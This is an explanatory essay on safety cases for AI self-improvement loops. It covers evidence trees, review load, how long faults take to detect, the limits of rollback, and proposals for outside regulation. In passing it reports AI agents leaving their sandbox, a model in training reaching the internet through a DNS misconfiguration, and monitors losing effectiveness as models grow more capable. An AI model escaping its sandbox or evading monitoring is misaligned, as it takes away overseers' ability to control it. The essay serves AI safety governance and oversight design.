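In the month it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI also proposed a check much earlier than a release gate. The guidelines in its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) would require a team to document its safety reasoning before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, the kind of structured argument that Google DeepMind requires before broad deployment. OpenAI calls such cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

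A safety case for an improvement loop has to cover a series of versions, most of which don't exist yet when people write the case. Separate safety cases for each training run would not be enough, because many of the loop's changes, such as edits to prompts, tools and tests, involve no training.

### What the case would have to claim

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes safety cases as made of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a true-or-false statement, such as "this gate misses at most 1% of unsafe changes". The evidence might be that the gate rejected all 300 unsafe changes that testers planted. The argument connects the evidence to the claim. By the 3/*n* rule, 300 rejections support a 1% limit if the planted changes resemble the unsafe ones that the proposer will really make. A critic should look hardest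 at that assumption, since anyone can check the arithmetic.

In its 2024 sketches of safety cases, Anthropic wrote that a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's safety in the real world is probably infeasible. It argued that a safety case should still be clear and checkable, and should ideally put a limit on the probability of catastrophe. The tree below shows what such a case might look like for a loop, using made-up percentages. A branch is marked "empty" if a gate that tests one change at one stage can't supply the evidence for it, even if the gate works perfectly.

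- Over the next 1,000 accepted changes, the chance of severe harm is at most 1%.
  - The chance that a dangerous fault enters the loop is at most 5%.
    - Unsafe changes that pass the gates account for at most 2%. Evidence: each gate's error rates and the base rate. (Partly filled)
      - The gates rarely miss the same unsafe change. Evidence: joint miss rates on planted changes. (Empty)
    - Harmful combinations of safe changes account for at most 2%. Evidence: tests that record which changes were active together, or a proof about the complete system. (Empty)
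    - The gradual loss of safeguards accounts for at most 1%. Evidence: tests of the margin after each round. (Empty)
  - If a fault enters, people find, stop and repair it before it does severe harm at least 80% of the time. Evidence: detection times, practice shutdowns and saved versions. (Partly filled)

The chances of a fault entering in each of the three ways add up to 5%, and recovery fails in at most 20% of those cases, so the chance of severe harm is at most 5% × 20% = 1%. If the developer has good evidence for everything except combinations, the chance that a fault enters could be as high as 100%, and the limit on severe harm rises to 20%, however good the gates are.

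### Why a written case can mislead

Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and a growing number of industries have followed. Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers have borrowed the name but left out much of the method. In the older industries, engineers start the case during design and revise it until the system goes out of service, so a hazard they identify early can change what they build. AI safety cases mostly justify a finished model on the grounds that its developer tested it and found nothing wrong. Aircraft engines, by contrast, are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and testing what happens when an engine part hits a bird is one step among many.

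A loop that relies on its acceptance gate has the same weakness. The gate can reject bad edits, but an engineer using the older method would also ask why the proposer keeps suggesting them, and would change how the proposer works.

Feakins and colleagues also object to separate cases for separate stages, such as a model's initial training, because decisions at one stage affect the others. OpenAI's guidelines are open to this objection because, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they cover only reinforcement learning and not internal or external deployment.

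OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a broader process in which a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before public release. At each stage, OpenAI judges whether all the protections together are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can access. These reviews cover the stages of a single model's life, but in a loop the accepted model also helps build its successor, so the safety case must include its effects on the next round.

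Specialists disagree about what a good safety argument looks like. Lee and colleagues cite a template for showing that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities as an example of the structured approach. Feakins and colleagues criticize what appears to be the same template because it supports a claim of "no risk of novel Cyberattack" directly with evidence, without arguing why that evidence is enough. That argument is needed because a low test score supports the claim only if the test was hard to game and the model performed as well as it could.

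A safety case can also become a formality that confirms a decision already made, which critics call "paper safety". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, has argued that safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that collecting evidence about risks throughout development is what a proper safety case is for. Greenblatt's worry still applies to any team that must argue its own project is safe, because such a team has an incentive to look for supporting evidence first.

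### What people can and cannot review

OpenAI's guidelines include a remedy for this. The journalist 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that someone must write a dissent report on each case, looking for flaws in the argument and independently estimating the risk. The training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or a vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run.

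The leaders all read the same case and the same dissent report, so their vetoes are not independent checks. A flaw that neither document mentions could easily get past all of them. The guidelines also require that auditors have enough access to check whether the case is valid, which helps because auditors can look at the evidence itself.

These reviews apply to whole runs. Reviewing individual changes is harder because there are so many. Suppose developers propose twice as many code changes after they start working with AI agents, while the merge rate (how often reviewers accept a change) and the revert rate (how often developers later undo one) stay the same.

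If twice as many changes went in and developers didn't have to undo an unusual share of them, that would be mildly reassuring. But it wouldn't show that reviewers were as careful as before. If their total review time stayed the same, a change that used to get an hour would now get 30 minutes.

Reverts count only the problems that somebody noticed. If hurried reviewers let hidden flaws through in 2% of merged changes instead of 1%, and people find and undo one flaw in ten, these reverts would rise from 0.1% to 0.2% of merged changes. Reverts made for other reasons could easily hide that difference. The flat merge rate would be just as ambiguous, because it could come from careful reviewers if quality had not changed, or from careless reviewers whatever the quality. It would be better to plant flawed changes among the real ones and count how many the reviewers approve at each volume of changes.

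### How far a fault spreads before anyone notices

Monitoring after a change takes effect can catch faults that reviewers missed, but the loop keeps accepting changes in the meantime. If it accepts 20 changes a day and a fault takes 14 days to detect, it will have accepted 280 more changes by then. The loop tested all of them with the fault present, so some may depend on it. If the fault affected the proposer or the evaluator, it may also have influenced which changes the loop made and accepted. The developer therefore has to re-examine all 280.

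At half an hour per change, one reviewer can check 16 changes in an eight-hour day. The loop adds 20 a day while it runs, so one reviewer would fall further behind every day. Two reviewers could check 32 a day and would catch up in about 23 days, or in about nine if the developer paused the loop.

The delay depends on how often the fault causes visible harm. Suppose it does so in one job out of 10,000 and the agent does 1,000 jobs a day. The first harm then occurs after ten days on average. If people recognize only one such event in five as a sign of a fault, the average delay is 50 days, and by then the loop has accepted 1,000 more changes.

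OpenAI's monitors react much faster to dramatic events. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the July attack, its new safeguards alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox. In a live case on 20 September, a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error in DNS, the system that looks up websites' network addresses. The monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

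A loop that accepts 20 changes a day accepts one every 72 minutes, so detection this fast would leave at most one later change to re-examine. But a monitor can look for an escape to the internet because it is a distinct event, while a new skill that slightly weakens a permission check may leave no such sign. Even break-ins can go unnoticed if nobody looks for them. Anthropic found the earliest of its three only about three months later, and this loop would accept about 1,800 changes in that time.

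Under the guidelines, monitors should have high recall, catching nearly all cases of the kinds of misbehavior developers already know about. OpenAI has found that models become harder to monitor as they become more capable. A detection rate measured in round 1 of a loop may therefore be too high for round 500.

An alert also has to lead to action. The guidelines require software to pause a run if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, which is a clear improvement on relying on staff to pause it. This rule would not have helped on 27 June, because the on-call staff responded to the alert and decided the run could continue.

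### What a rollback can restore

OpenAI has made stopping a model much faster. It says its Control Room system cuts off further output from a research job within 35 seconds of a stop order. The control is built into the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams don't each have to build their own off switch. In the September incident, however, 18 minutes passed before a person began reviewing the alert, and that delay would have mattered far more than the 35 seconds needed to stop the model.

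Stopping a model doesn't undo anything it has done, and a rollback can undo only part of it:

| What the fault affected | Can the developer restore it? |
|---|---|
| Code, prompts, skills and tools | Yes, from a saved version |
| Model weights | Yes, from a saved copy, but the training since then is lost |
| Logs and test records | Only if the developer kept copies that the agent couldn't alter |
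| Later models that learned from the faulty model's output | Only by retraining them without that output |
| Stolen data, published software and damage to other systems | No |
| Methods that other people or models have already learned | No |

Rolling back a faulty change requires care even in the easy cases. If a developer removes the change but keeps the 280 that followed, nobody has tested the resulting combination. One of those later changes may also have replaced a safeguard on the assumption that the removed change would stay. The developer should therefore treat this kind of rollback as a new candidate change and send it through the gates. Restoring the complete version from before the fault is safer, but it loses all 280 later changes.

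Saved versions also help to find the fault. If a developer knows that the fault entered with one of the last 280 changes, testing the middle version shows which half contains it, and repeating this finds the change that introduced it in at most nine tests. This works only if the test reliably reveals the fault and the fault stays once it appears. With a compositional failure, the search finds the change that completed the harmful combination, which may be fine on its own. In the example of Bob and the bank account, it would find whichever of the two updates came later.

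Training data is the hardest part to clean up inside the company. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that OpenAI wants training pipelines to make every later use of a misaligned model easy to trace, such as generating data or grading answers, so that the company can remove the effects. Deleting only the suspicious outputs may not be enough, since models in the subliminal learning experiments passed on traits through data that looked harmless. A developer would have to remove everything the model had contributed and retrain every model that had learned from it. That requires a complete record made before anyone suspects a problem. OpenAI's guidelines therefore recommend storing each agent transcript so that it can't be changed once written, according to The Indian Express.

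### When the loop needs testing again

Lee and colleagues point out that in traditional engineering, the argument for a system's safety stays largely stable until the next design change. In a loop that accepts 20 changes a day, the design changes about once an hour. Repeating every safety test each time would be extremely expensive, but if nobody updates the safety argument, it soon describes an outdated version of the system.

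A case therefore needs an expiry date. Feakins and colleagues describe an earlier framework for AI safety cases that limits each case to a "deployment window". For a loop, the window should also end after a certain number of accepted changes, because 14 quiet days and 14 days with 280 changes do not age the evidence equally. Some events should end it at once:

| Event | What to test again |
|---|---|
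| A change to the evaluator, a monitor or safety text | The gates' error rates and the margin |
| A new model in the same harness | All safety tests, including those with safeguards removed |
| A new tool, permission or data source | Combinations that involve it |
| An outside supplier updates a model the loop uses | Every check that relies on that model |
| 100 accepted changes since the last full test | The complete current version, compared with the first |
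| A real incident | Every claim that the incident contradicts |

Lee and colleagues note that a company may use a language model that another company updates without notice. If a loop uses such a model as its judge, the judge can change even though the loop has accepted no changes.

Testing the whole system after every 100 changes keeps the amount of testing manageable, since a full test of 3,000 runs would then average 30 runs per change. But at 20 changes a day, a fault could spread for up to five days before the test.

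卜 reports that OpenAI's guidelines require the company to immediately start a plan for pausing all affected runs if a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate a safety case. The September breach shows why this rule is useful. In August, OpenAI had described a network in which a single breach would not be enough to reach the internet. A month later, a configuration error let a model reach it, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. A written safety case would have shown in advance which runs depended on the claim about the network.

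### Proposals for rules from outside

The rules described so far are ones a company would apply to itself. Proposals for outside rules differ mainly in what would trigger them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass an agreed level of capability. OpenAI proposes to base the levels on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, and on other evaluations. To pass the first level, a company would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model.

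OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the scores OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. In an improvement loop, an edit to the harness can also make an agent much more capable without changing the model's weights, so the model's perplexity stays the same. A loop that improved only its harness could not trigger a rule based on perplexity alone.

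A rule could instead depend on how the loop works. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit, Jackson asks how to tell recursive self-improvement from routine AI development and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Those questions are a better starting point for rules about loops. A regulator could, for example, require a full safety case once a closed loop can edit its own evaluator, regardless of its models' test scores.

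*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) cites a simpler rule from an international group of scientists, a red line against any AI system improving itself without explicit human approval. The rule's effect would depend on what people have to approve. Requiring approval for every change would ban closed loops, but if people only had to approve the start of the loop, one approval could cover thousands of changes.

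A regulator has to know when a company has reached the trigger, whatever it is. Sarma and colleagues at RAND look for policies that would work across a range of plausible futures, because AI could improve faster than institutions adapt. If the reporting gaps they identify were filled, a regulator would know how far a loop has closed, but little about whether it is safe. To judge safety, the regulator would also need the company to report the number of changes since its last full test, how long it takes to detect faults, and how often its gates miss the same planted change.

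Britain's AISI has worked more on the arguments themselves. It made safety cases a research topic in 2024, and its researchers have since written templates for them, including one for keeping a model under control, as Feakins and colleagues describe. This work could show companies how to write a case once a threshold requires one. Lee and colleagues suggest that government bodies or accredited outsiders could then check the case, and that a registry could keep the approved versions so auditors can trace changes.

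### Would such demands stop useful work?

Developers can reasonably object that nobody can fill in the whole tree today. For example, nobody has measured the rate of harmful combinations for any deployed loop. Requiring every branch to be filled in before a loop could start would in effect ban improvement loops, including those that fix bugs or make models safer.

Even weaker demands slow development. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", and in November that its safety requirements slow model releases. It also says that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it didn't know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

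The best reply is to make the demands depend on what the loop can affect. A loop that tunes a small program in a sealed sandbox can't do severe harm whatever changes it accepts, so its safety case can rest almost entirely on the sandbox. A loop whose changes reach customers or the next frontier model needs evidence for the other branches too. OpenAI already applies part of this idea by training frontier models without live internet access, then relying more on alignment and other controls as the models gain access. The September breach shows why the sandbox claim should be tested as hard as any other.

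Some of the burdens are also smaller than they sound. Spending an hour reviewing each of 20 accepted changes a day would take two and a half full-time reviewers, which a leading AI company can easily afford. Neither OpenAI's 11-day halt nor Anthropic's six-week delay to the initial training of new frontier models ended a research program. Anthropic says its decision had nothing to do with any safety incident.

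Competition is a harder problem, because a careful company may fall behind one that skips the tests. OpenAI argues that common standards would remove this disadvantage, which is true if every serious competitor follows them. Its proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

Instead of shutting the loop down, a developer that can't meet a demand can freeze the evaluator, keep a person involved in the riskiest kinds of change, or run the loop more slowly. If a fault takes 14 days to detect, a loop that accepts five changes a day leaves 70 later changes to re-examine, compared with 280 at 20 changes a day.
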